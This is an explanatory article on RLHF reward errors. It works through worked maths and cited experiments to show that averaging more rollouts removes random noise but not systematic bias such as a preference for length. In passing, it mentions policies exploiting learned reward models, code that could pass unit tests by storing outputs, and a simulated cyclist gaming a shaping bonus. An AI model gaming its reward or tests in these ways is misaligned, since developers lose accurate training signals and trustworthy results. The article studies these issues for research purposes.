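# Can averaging more samples or labels correct a biased reward in RLHF?

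## How feedback becomes a training signal, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on that network's scores. These scores are always partly wrong. Some errors are random and differ each time, while others recur whenever the model gives the same kind of answer.

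*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that raters slightly favoured long answers in WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time. After RLHF on those comparisons, the model's average answer grew from 100 tokens (word pieces) to 230. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a bias towards length across several ways of collecting preferences, though *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found it modest. Because the bias is slight and the dataset is not huge, a developer might treat it like the error in a small poll and expect it to cancel out with ten times as many labels, or ten times as many sampled answers at each training step.

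Not all of the 55.7% is error, since a longer answer may contain more of what the reader needs. Under the more careful standard in *One Bias After Another* (2026), length should not affect the reward when correctness is held fixed. Only the part of the preference that the designers would not want counts as error. Whether more data would remove that part depends on what the extra data average over, which depends on how the pipeline works.

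### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Developers then collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and optimize the language model against the reward model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). To collect the preferences, they have the model write two or more answers to each prompt and ask raters which they prefer. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.

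The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*, and it makes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even split. A gap of 1 means 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a split of 55.7% to 44.3% corresponds to a gap of about 0.23. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the split, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

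The reward model is itself a language model, with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small on average, where *y*<sub>c</sub> is the answer the rater chose and *y*<sub>r</sub> the one the rater rejected:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, whatever the rater's reason for the choice.

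The Bradley-Terry model already allows for chance, since it predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to another rather than each individual verdict. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowd workers, and of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. These figures don't measure how wrong the labels are, because they don't separate random errors from systematic ones. When two raters disagree about which answer is better, at least one of them has departed from what the designers intended, but raters who agree may share a bias, and shared biases raise the agreement rate.

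The reward model's score is a proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which is the score an answer would get if it were judged exactly as the designers intend. Nobody can look up the true reward. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) adds that for matters of taste it may not exist, because people's preferences can be inconsistent. Anyone who claims that a reward is biased must therefore have decided what it should have been.

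### From scores to a change in the model

In the last step, the language model, with parameters θ, becomes the policy π(*y* | *x*), a probability distribution over answers *y* to a prompt *x*. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. Each sampled and scored answer is called a rollout.

The aim is to change θ so that the expected reward *J* rises. Computing *J* directly would mean summing the reward over every possible answer, weighted by its probability, which is hopeless for text. There is a way round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the whole sum turns into an average over answers that the policy produces by itself:

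$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. The term ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely, and the reward *R* sets how hard to push in that direction. Ronald Williams published the corresponding algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. In practice a developer replaces the expectation with the mean over *K* rollouts:

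$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(x_k,y_k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x_k)$$

With a small *K* this estimate is noisy, since a batch may happen to contain unusually good or odd answers. Developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from every *R*. The expected gradient stays the same because the answers' probabilities must sum to one, so subtracting the same amount from every reward has no effect on average. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each prompt and used the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each one.

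For years most RLHF used a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips updates that would move the policy too far at once. The plain formula still describes such training fairly well. In RLHF runs with Llama and Pythia models, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate.

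One more term belongs in *R*. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log ratio, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It does not change the reward model's scores. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β, the WebGPT model's answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, which was still longer than before training. On another dataset, made up of machine-generated preferences for dialogue, the same change did not reduce answer length.

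### Rewards from a verifier

Much of the recent evidence on reward errors comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. In one of Lambert's examples, the model must find the sum of the primes below 20. The verifier extracts the final number from the answer and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the verifier can be a set of unit tests. Lambert's example tests a Fibonacci function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

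The second example also shows how a verifier can err, since a function that only stored those three outputs would pass. Even so, developers have often trusted rules more than learned scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The team didn't use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty, partly because they consider rewards from verifiers harder to game. If a verifier does have a gap, the policy may therefore lack one of its usual restraints.

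The standard algorithm in this setting is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also from DeepSeek. The policy writes a group of *G* answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm rates each against the rest. In the form that *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system, gives, the advantage of answer *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

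The advantage replaces the reward in the REINFORCE formula, so training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This is why many teams select problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

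Because each answer's advantage is relative to the rest of its group, one wrong verdict changes every advantage in the group. If the verifier mistakenly passes one of the six wrong answers, that answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1.29. The advantages of the two correct answers fall from 1.73 to 1.29, and those of the five remaining wrong answers fall from −0.58 to −0.77.

### Bias, variance and the two kinds of error

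A bathroom scale is enough to fix the vocabulary. Somebody who weighs exactly 70 kg steps on it many times. The readings average 72 kg, and individual readings scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 1 kg. The bias is the distance from the average reading to the truth, here 2 kg. The variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average, here 1 kg². The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth, and it is always the sum of two parts:

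$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} = 2^2 + 1 = 5\ \text{kg}^2$$

Averaging many readings shrinks the scatter and leaves the 2 kg where it was.

Bias here is a property of the measurement, and a rater can introduce it without being prejudiced. A fair rater who lacks the time to check a long answer, and gives it the benefit of the doubt, produces a biased reward. A rater's prejudices bias the reward only if they affect how the rater judges the answers.

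For rewards, the error is the proxy reward minus the true reward. It is a random error if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the prompt or the answer and takes a fresh value each time. A rater who now and then clicks the wrong button makes random errors. It is a systematic error if it depends on features of the prompt or the answer, such as length or a confident tone, and so repeats whenever those features recur. The reward bias *b* is the average error for a given prompt and answer:

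$$b(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{proxy reward} \mid x,y\big] - \text{true reward}(x,y)$$

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It distinguishes noise, which averages zero and is independent of the actions taken so far, from bias, which is a fixed function of situation and action. This definition of noise is narrower than random error, and the difference matters for verifiers. Suppose a verifier reverses each verdict with probability 0.1, regardless of the answer. All its errors are random, but correct answers earn 0.9 on average instead of 1, and wrong answers earn 0.1 instead of 0. The reward bias is therefore −0.1 for correct answers and +0.1 for wrong ones. So random errors can produce a reward bias, but only one that depends solely on the true reward.

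Random and systematic errors can look identical in a single comparison. A rater who picks the longer and worse of two answers may have slipped or may have been impressed by the length, and a habit of favoring length shows only over many comparisons. A systematic error can also run in an unexpected direction. *One Bias After Another* tested reward models on correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, and on correct answers padded with extra words. An older model rewarded the padding and some of the newest ones penalized it, both of which are systematic errors.

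### Four things a developer can increase

"More data" can mean four different purchases, and each averages over a different source of randomness.

- Rollouts per update. The policy samples more answers before each change to its parameters. This averages over the luck of which answers came up, and over any scoring noise that is fresh for each of them.
- Labelled comparisons. Raters judge more pairs, and the reward model trains on a larger set. This averages over which prompts and answers happened to land in the dataset, and over the slips that raters made on them. The raw count can flatter: ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but all 36 share one prompt and, as Lambert warns, they are highly correlated.
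- Raters per comparison. Several people judge the same pair and the developer pools their verdicts, which averages over differences between one person and the next. Timor and colleagues mention this as a way of paying more per reward to get a less noisy one.
- Reward models. The developer trains several and averages their scores. Wang and colleagues trained ten on the same preference data, each time in a different random order. Such an average runs over the accidents of training, while the labels stay the same for all ten.

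The developer with the long-winded model had two of these in mind. The same reward model would score all the rollouts, even if there were ten times as many. The developer could train a new reward model on ten times as many labels, but those labels would come from people with the same preference for longer responses.

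## What averaging more rollouts removes and what it leaves

Scoring ten times as many rollouts with the same reward model reduces the variance of the estimated policy gradient, but the estimate comes close to the true gradient only if the errors in the scores cancel. Timor and colleagues prove one result about random noise in the reward and another about a fixed bias, which together show which errors extra rollouts remove and which they leave. Their paper is mainly about policies that train inside a learned simulator, but these results require only a policy, a reward and the REINFORCE estimator, so they apply to RLHF too.

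### Noise that is fresh on each rollout

In RLHF the reward model usually scores the complete answer once. Write *r* for the answer's true reward, *s* for the vector ∇ log π(*y* | *x*), and *g* for the true gradient, which is the average of *r s* over the policy's own answers. Suppose the policy receives *r* + η instead of *r*, where η is noise with mean zero and variance *v*. A single rollout then gives the estimate

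$$(r+\eta)\,s = r\,s + \eta\,s$$

The first term is what a perfect reward would have given. The second averages zero, because η has mean zero whichever answer came up. The expected estimate is therefore still *g*. The noise does widen the scatter, by *v* times the average squared length of *s*, and taking the mean of *K* independent rollouts divides that by *K*:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = g, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat g] = \mathrm{Var}[\hat g]_{\text{no noise}} + \frac{v\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}{K}$$

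The variance of a vector here means the sum of the variances of its coordinates. With enough rollouts, a noisy reward moves the policy in the same direction as a perfect one.

Their theorem covers sequences of *H* actions, each with its own noisy reward. The extra variance is then at most

$$\frac{v\,H\,W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where *W*² is the average, over rollouts, of the largest squared length of ∇ log π at any step. The discount factor γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. The bound grows with *H* because there are more noisy rewards, and with γ because each of them affects the credit for more of the earlier actions. For several actions there is a small gap in the result, since the estimator leaves out a factor of γ<sup>*t*</sup> that belongs in the exact gradient. With a single action the gap disappears. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a single action is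 the better description of RLHF anyway, because the reward model judges only complete answers and partial ones have no true reward.

### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that every rollout gets its own draw of noise, independent of the answer and of all other draws. Occasional slips by a rater who scores each rollout separately come close to meeting it. A trained reward model's errors do not, because the model gives the same answer the same score every time, so sampling that answer again repeats the error. The noise must also have mean zero for each individual answer. A rater who scores long answers too high and short ones too low fails this condition, even if the errors cancel out over the dataset.

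The rollouts have to be independent and come from the policy the developer is updating. *K* is therefore not simply the batch size, because eight answers to one prompt share whatever is peculiar to that prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) splits the gradient's variance into a part within prompts and a part between them. More answers per prompt shrink only the first. With the total number of answers fixed, eight per prompt gave a noisier gradient than a batch spread over more prompts. This may matter little in practice, though. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), varying the answers per prompt between 8 and 32 at a fixed total left the fitted learning curves almost unchanged.

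The theorem also requires the squared length of ∇ log π to have a finite average. More importantly, it covers only the plain REINFORCE mean, without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the variance of a GRPO update still falls in inverse proportion to the number of rollouts per prompt, under a mild condition on how much any one rollout can change the result. However, the division can bias the expected update. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes Dr.GRPO, which keeps the group mean as a baseline but drops the division, as the unbiased form.

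Because the division is nonlinear, two kinds of noise can give the same expected reward but different expected advantages. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and flipped 10% of the unit-test results in four different patterns, all with the same effect on the expected reward. The best validation score was 0.900 without noise, about 0.89 when each flip applied to the whole group of answers, and between 0.85 and 0.87 when flips applied to answers separately. Some patterns had only two training runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that the result for REINFORCE holds only approximately for GRPO.

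### A bias that repeats

With a fixed reward bias *b*(*x*, *y*) in place of the noise, the expected estimate becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r+b)\,s\big] = g + \nabla_\theta B(\theta), \qquad B(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[b(x,y)\big]$$

*B* is the average bias over the answers the policy currently gives. Its gradient, the bias gradient, points towards parameters that make overrated answers more common. A bias that is the same for every answer to a prompt therefore has no gradient and does no harm.

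To find the total error, split the distance between the estimate and the true gradient into two parts, the estimate's deviation from its own average and the bias gradient. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which averages zero because the deviation does. If *V* is the variance of the estimate from one rollout, including any noise, then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{V}{K} + \|\nabla_\theta B(\theta)\|^2$$

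As with the bathroom scale, averaging shrinks only the first term, since *K* does not appear in the second.

### An example with two answers

In a simple example, a policy with one parameter θ chooses between two answers, giving the first with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−θ</sup>). At θ = 0, both are equally likely. Their true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, so training should raise θ. The reward model overrates the second answer by 0.3, scoring it 1.1, and every score also has fresh noise with variance 1.

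At this point *s* is +0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. The true gradient and the expected estimate are

$$g = \tfrac12(0.5)(1.0) - \tfrac12(0.5)(0.8) = 0.05, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \tfrac12(0.5)(1.0) - \tfrac12(0.5)(1.1) = -0.025$$

The bias gradient is the difference, −0.075, and its square is about 0.0056. One rollout has a variance of 0.526, of which 0.25 comes from the noise and the rest from the random sampling of answers. Averaging *K* rollouts therefore gives a mean squared error of about 0.526/*K* + 0.0056, and the two terms are equal near *K* = 93.

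| Rollouts (*K*) | Mean squared error, with the bias | Chance that the step raises θ, with the bias | Chance that the step raises θ, without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0582 | 46% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.0109 | 37% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.0062 | 14% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0057 | 0.03% | over 99.99% |

The percentages treat the average of *K* estimates as normally distributed. More rollouts make the right step nearly certain when the reward is unbiased, but with the biased reward they make the wrong step nearly certain, even as the mean squared error keeps falling. At ten rollouts with the biased reward, the policy chose almost at random, which was better here than following a precise estimate.

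Other ways of reducing variance have the same effect. If the developer subtracts a baseline of 1.05, the average proxy reward, the variance of a one-rollout estimate falls from 0.526 to 0.25. The expected estimate stays at −0.025, so the chance of a correct step at *K* = 100 drops from 37% to 31%.

Averaging removes the noise in this example because the scorer draws it afresh on every rollout. If the scorer instead drew its noise once for each answer and reused it on every rollout, as a reward model with a random but permanent error would, the noise would contribute about 0.125 to the mean squared error however large *K* was. That is 22 times the squared bias gradient. The noise would contribute less if the policy wrote thousands of different answers, because their separate errors could partly cancel.

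### From one update to a whole training run

Both results concern a single update, with θ held fixed. They don't determine the final policy, because the bias gradient depends on θ and changes as the policy learns. In the two-answer case, each step along the expected estimate makes the second answer more likely, and the policy ends up always giving it. The average proxy reward rises from 1.05 to 1.1, and the average true reward falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

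A training run has hundreds or thousands of updates, so errors from fresh noise largely average out over time, even with a small *K*. As long as the policy moves slowly, a hundred updates of 100 rollouts carry about as much information as one update of 10,000.

Experiments by Plesner and colleagues support this. They redrew the noise each time a problem reappeared in training and tested the trained models with an error-free verifier. When they inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen 20% of groups, the model still finished within 1 percentage point of the clean score of 0.890. At 30% it lost 2 points, and at 40% or more the loss was substantial. These estimates are imprecise; at 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

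By the same arithmetic, a bias that repeats over *T* slow updates accumulates like *T*, while random error accumulates like √*T*. In the example, a hundred updates of 100 rollouts would push θ the wrong way about as reliably as one update of 10,000. Later updates would cancel the bias only if the bias gradient reversed direction during training. This can happen, but averaging does not cause it.

Plesner and colleagues note that their controlled noise does not model a verifier's persistent blind spots. They came closer when they replaced the unit tests with a language model judge that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests and 0.487 before training. The judges differed in both how often they erred and what kinds of errors they made, and each had only one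 run, so it is unknown how much of the drop in score was due to repeated errors.

Optimization theory has a general version of this limit. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step follows a noisy gradient that may also have a bias. They let the bias have a part proportional to the true gradient and a part that is not:

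$$\|\text{bias}\|^2 \le m\,\|\nabla f\|^2 + \zeta^2$$

Here *f* is the function to minimize, which for RLHF is minus the expected true reward. For a small enough step size α, and with *K* rollouts per step, their bound on the average squared gradient after *T* steps becomes

$$\frac{2F}{\alpha T(1-m)} + \frac{\alpha L V}{K(1-m)} + \frac{\zeta^2}{1-m}$$

where *F* is the starting distance from the minimum in terms of *f*, *L* limits how quickly the gradient can change, and *V* is now the most that the variance of one rollout reaches during the run. More steps shrink the first term. Smaller steps or more rollouts shrink the second. The third is an error floor that depends on neither, and Ajalloeian and Stich show that it is tight by constructing a case where training comes to rest exactly there, with the bias cancelling the true gradient.

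The floor disappears when ζ is zero and *m* is below 1, meaning the bias is always smaller than the true gradient. Training then still converges, but more slowly. If the reward model had overrated the second answer by 0.1, the bias gradient would have been half the size of the true gradient at every θ, and the policy would have learned the right answer at half speed. At 0.3, the bias gradient is one and a half times the true gradient everywhere, so convergence is no longer guaranteed.

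The bound can also mislead, because it limits the size of the gradient, not the loss of reward. In the two-answer case, both gradients approach zero as the policy converges on the worse answer. Ajalloeian and Stich give a starker example, a function with a slope of 1 to the right of its minimum and a constant bias of −2. Every step from that side moves further from the minimum, however small the steps are.

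They also tested the floor numerically on a ten-dimensional least-squares problem by adding a constant to every gradient. A small bias affected the final error only when there was no noise, while a larger one determined the final error by itself. Noise can therefore hide a bias until better averaging reduces the noise. The theory covers plain SGD, but much RLHF training uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate of the gradient, so the formula doesn't predict where a particular run will stall.

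### When variance is the bottleneck

Extra rollouts can still help, because the noise in real training can be large. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt and between 64 and 4,096 prompts per update. If noise dominates a gradient, the length of the averaged gradient should fall in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size. The length followed this pattern almost exactly up to 1,024 prompts, or 8,192 answers. Beyond that it fell more slowly, and doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts cut it by 18% instead of the expected 29%.

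Learning followed the same pattern. With batches of 128 to 1,024 prompts, the model needed about 123,000 answers in total to reach 77% on competition problems, and larger batches reached that score up to 29% faster on the same hardware. With 2,048 prompts, it needed 60% more answers. These gains depended on raising the learning rate along with the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers.

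As the noise disappears, the length of the averaged gradient approaches the length of the sum of *g* and the bias gradient. A flat curve is therefore evidence that little noise is left, but not that the averaged gradient points in the right direction.

When the rewards are accurate, more rollouts produce better models. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026), going from 1 rollout to 64 raised test accuracy on mathematics problems by 4 to 17 percentage points across six pairs of model and dataset. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that models trained with larger batches improved more slowly at first but levelled off at a higher score.

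Two years before Li and colleagues, Ahmadian and colleagues argued that variance matters little in practice in RLHF. Earlier work had found REINFORCE too noisy for language, but its models started from random or weak parameters. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. To test the idea, they varied a PPO setting that controls how much the gradient relies on a second network's estimates of future reward. Relying on these estimates more lowers the gradient's variance but adds some bias, and each step in that direction gave a lower final reward.

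The bias in that experiment comes from the second network's guesses, which distort the estimate of the proxy reward's gradient, and not from the reward itself. The curves track the training reward, so they could not have revealed a faulty reward model. The experiment also conflicts with the newer results less than it first appears to. Ahmadian and colleagues showed that lower variance was not worth the added bias, whereas Li and colleagues lowered variance by sampling more, which adds no bias.

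The number of rollouts a policy needs can also change during training. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, divide the variance of the gradient estimate by the squared length of the true gradient. In the control systems they analyse, this ratio typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum. They did not study language models, but the ratio also rises for the two-answer policy. With an unbiased reward and the average reward as a baseline, the ratio for one rollout rises from 100 when the answers are equally likely to about 2,600 when the policy gives the better answer 99% of the time.

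Low reward variance can also slow learning, and the slowdown can be mistaken for the effect of noisy gradient estimates. Reward variance is the spread of the rewards among the answers that a policy is likely to give, and it is separate from the variance of the gradient estimate. If a reward model gives all likely answers nearly the same score, the true gradient of the objective is close to zero. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Their proof assumes exact gradients, which are equivalent to averaging infinitely many rollouts, so more sampling can't remove the delay.

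In Razin and colleagues' main experiment, a strong reward model served as the true reward, and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on several proxies for it. One proxy ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, with a reward variance of 0.111. The policy improved more slowly with this proxy than with others that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly but had variances from 0.314 to 0.630. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the inaccurate proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when the policy trained on a proxy, and in some cases it fell.

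## Reward errors that leave the direction of learning unchanged

A reward bias affects training through its gradient, so its size alone is a poor measure of the harm. A rater can misjudge every answer by a wide margin and still train the same policy as a perfect judge, as long as the errors don't change how the answers to a prompt compare.

### Errors that all answers to a prompt share

Suppose the reward bias depends only on the prompt, so that every answer to *x* gets the same error *c*(*x*). Its contribution to the expected policy gradient for that prompt is

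$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[c(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = c(x)\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = c(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the same identity as the policy gradient formula. The probabilities sum to one for every θ, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This is also why developers can subtract a baseline from the reward.

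The proof concerns the average update, so a shared error can still add variance in a finite batch. If a rater adds 10 to both rewards in the two-answer example, with no other noise, the expected gradient stays at 0.05 but the variance of a one-rollout estimate rises from 0.20 to 29.7. Subtracting the average reward removes this extra variance. Plesner and colleagues note that in GRPO, a disturbance shared by every answer in a group cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group mean.

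The error must be the same for all answers, though. On a scale from 1 to 5, a generous rater may give both a good answer and an excellent one a 5, which erases the difference between them. The prompt must also be outside the policy's control. In a long conversation, the policy's replies influence what the user asks next, so a rater who scores answers about cooking generously can reward the policy for steering the conversation towards food.

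### Rescaling and shaping

If a rater multiplies every true reward by a positive number *a*, the expected gradient becomes *a g*. Its direction stays the same, and the developer can offset the change in length by adjusting the learning rate. GRPO removes *a* when it divides by the standard deviation. If *a* varies from prompt to prompt, each prompt's gradient keeps its direction, but some prompts count for more in the total gradient. With plain REINFORCE, this matters when a change that helps on one prompt hurts on another.

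Scale also matters once there is a KL penalty. At the best policy, the penalized reward must be the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability to the answer with more would raise the average. For any two answers this gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

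An error that depends only on the prompt still cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to that prompt. Doubling all these differences has the same effect as halving β, so the policy ends up further from the starting model.

Tasks with several steps allow a wider class of harmless errors, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Over a sequence of *H* steps, nearly all the added terms cancel:

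$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^H\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero in every final state, only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains, and that depends on the prompt alone. Without discounting, a coding agent could therefore earn an extra 0.3 for finding the faulty file, as long as it gives the 0.3 back when it finishes, whether or not it has fixed the bug. A bonus that the agent keeps can change what it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell describe a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, and it learned to ride in small circles near the start. They also proved that a bonus that depends only on the step taken is not safe in every environment unless it comes from a potential.

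### Four raters

In the two-answer example, suppose the better answer is 100 tokens long and the worse one is 400. The policy and the starting model give each answer half the time. The table shows the expected gradient for several raters and how often the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would give the better answer.

| Rater | Score of better answer | Score of worse answer | Expected gradient | Better answer's final share |
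|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 88% |
| Generous on this topic (adds 0.3) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 88% |
| Doubles all differences | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 98% |
| Favours length (adds 0.1 per 100 tokens) | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.025 | 27% |
| Favours length, but both answers have 400 tokens | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 88% |

The last two rows describe the same rater with the same preference. The preference does no harm while all answers are equally long, and a fixed format that enforces that length keeps it harmless. But if the policy merely happens to write answers of one length, the bias gradient appears as soon as the policy samples a longer one. A developer who had checked the rater only on answers of equal length would have missed the bias.

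### Random flips of a right-or-wrong reward

Verifiers that err at random are a useful special case. Let the true reward *r* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The verifier passes wrong answers at the false-positive rate, FP, and rejects right answers at the false-negative rate, FN. The average observed reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed reward} \mid r] = r\,(1-\mathrm{FN}) + (1-r)\,\mathrm{FP} = \mathrm{FP} + J\,r, \qquad J = 1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$$

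*J* is Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It equals the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. The formula rescales the reward by *J* and adds a constant that every answer shares, and neither change alters the direction of learning as long as *J* is positive. The expected REINFORCE gradient is therefore *J g*, provided the error rates depend only on whether the answer is right.

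With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.7 and wrong answers 0.2. The difference, *J*, is 0.5, so the gradient is half as long but still moves the policy toward correct answers. If both error rates are 60%, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6, *J* is −0.2, and the gradient moves the policy toward wrong answers.

The verifier's accuracy can hide this. A verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones has a *J* of zero, but if 90% of the policy's answers are right, its verdicts are still correct 82% of the time.

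If *J* is positive, more rollouts can make up for the weaker signal. A large model's gradient estimate is mostly noise, so when the true signal is halved, the same precision requires roughly four times as many rollouts. If only 10% of answers are right, flips at the 20% and 30% rates also double the variance of the reward, and the requirement is closer to eight times as many. If *J* is negative, more rollouts make it more certain that the policy will learn the wrong thing.

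### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect of such flips over a whole GRPO run. They follow *p*, the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer. In their simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, *p* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* sets the direction. A positive *J* drives *p* to zero, a negative one drives it to one, and at *J* = 0 there is only random drift. As long as *J* is positive, noise changes the rate of learning and leaves its fate alone. A policy that never gives a right answer stays at *p* = 1 even with a perfect verifier.

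Rad and colleagues estimate that training with *J* = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier, but their equation implies a longer delay towards the end. With the 20% and 30% error rates and a policy that starts with half its answers right, cutting wrong answers to 10% takes 2.4 times as long, and cutting them to 1% takes about 5 times as long. As wrong answers become rare, a perfect verifier's rewards vary less, so σ shrinks and dividing by it magnifies the remaining signal. False negatives prevent this by keeping σ near 0.46.

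To test the theory, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty, and flipped each answer's verdict independently. The table gives the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on the first attempt after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved 12.8%.

| *J* | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
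|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

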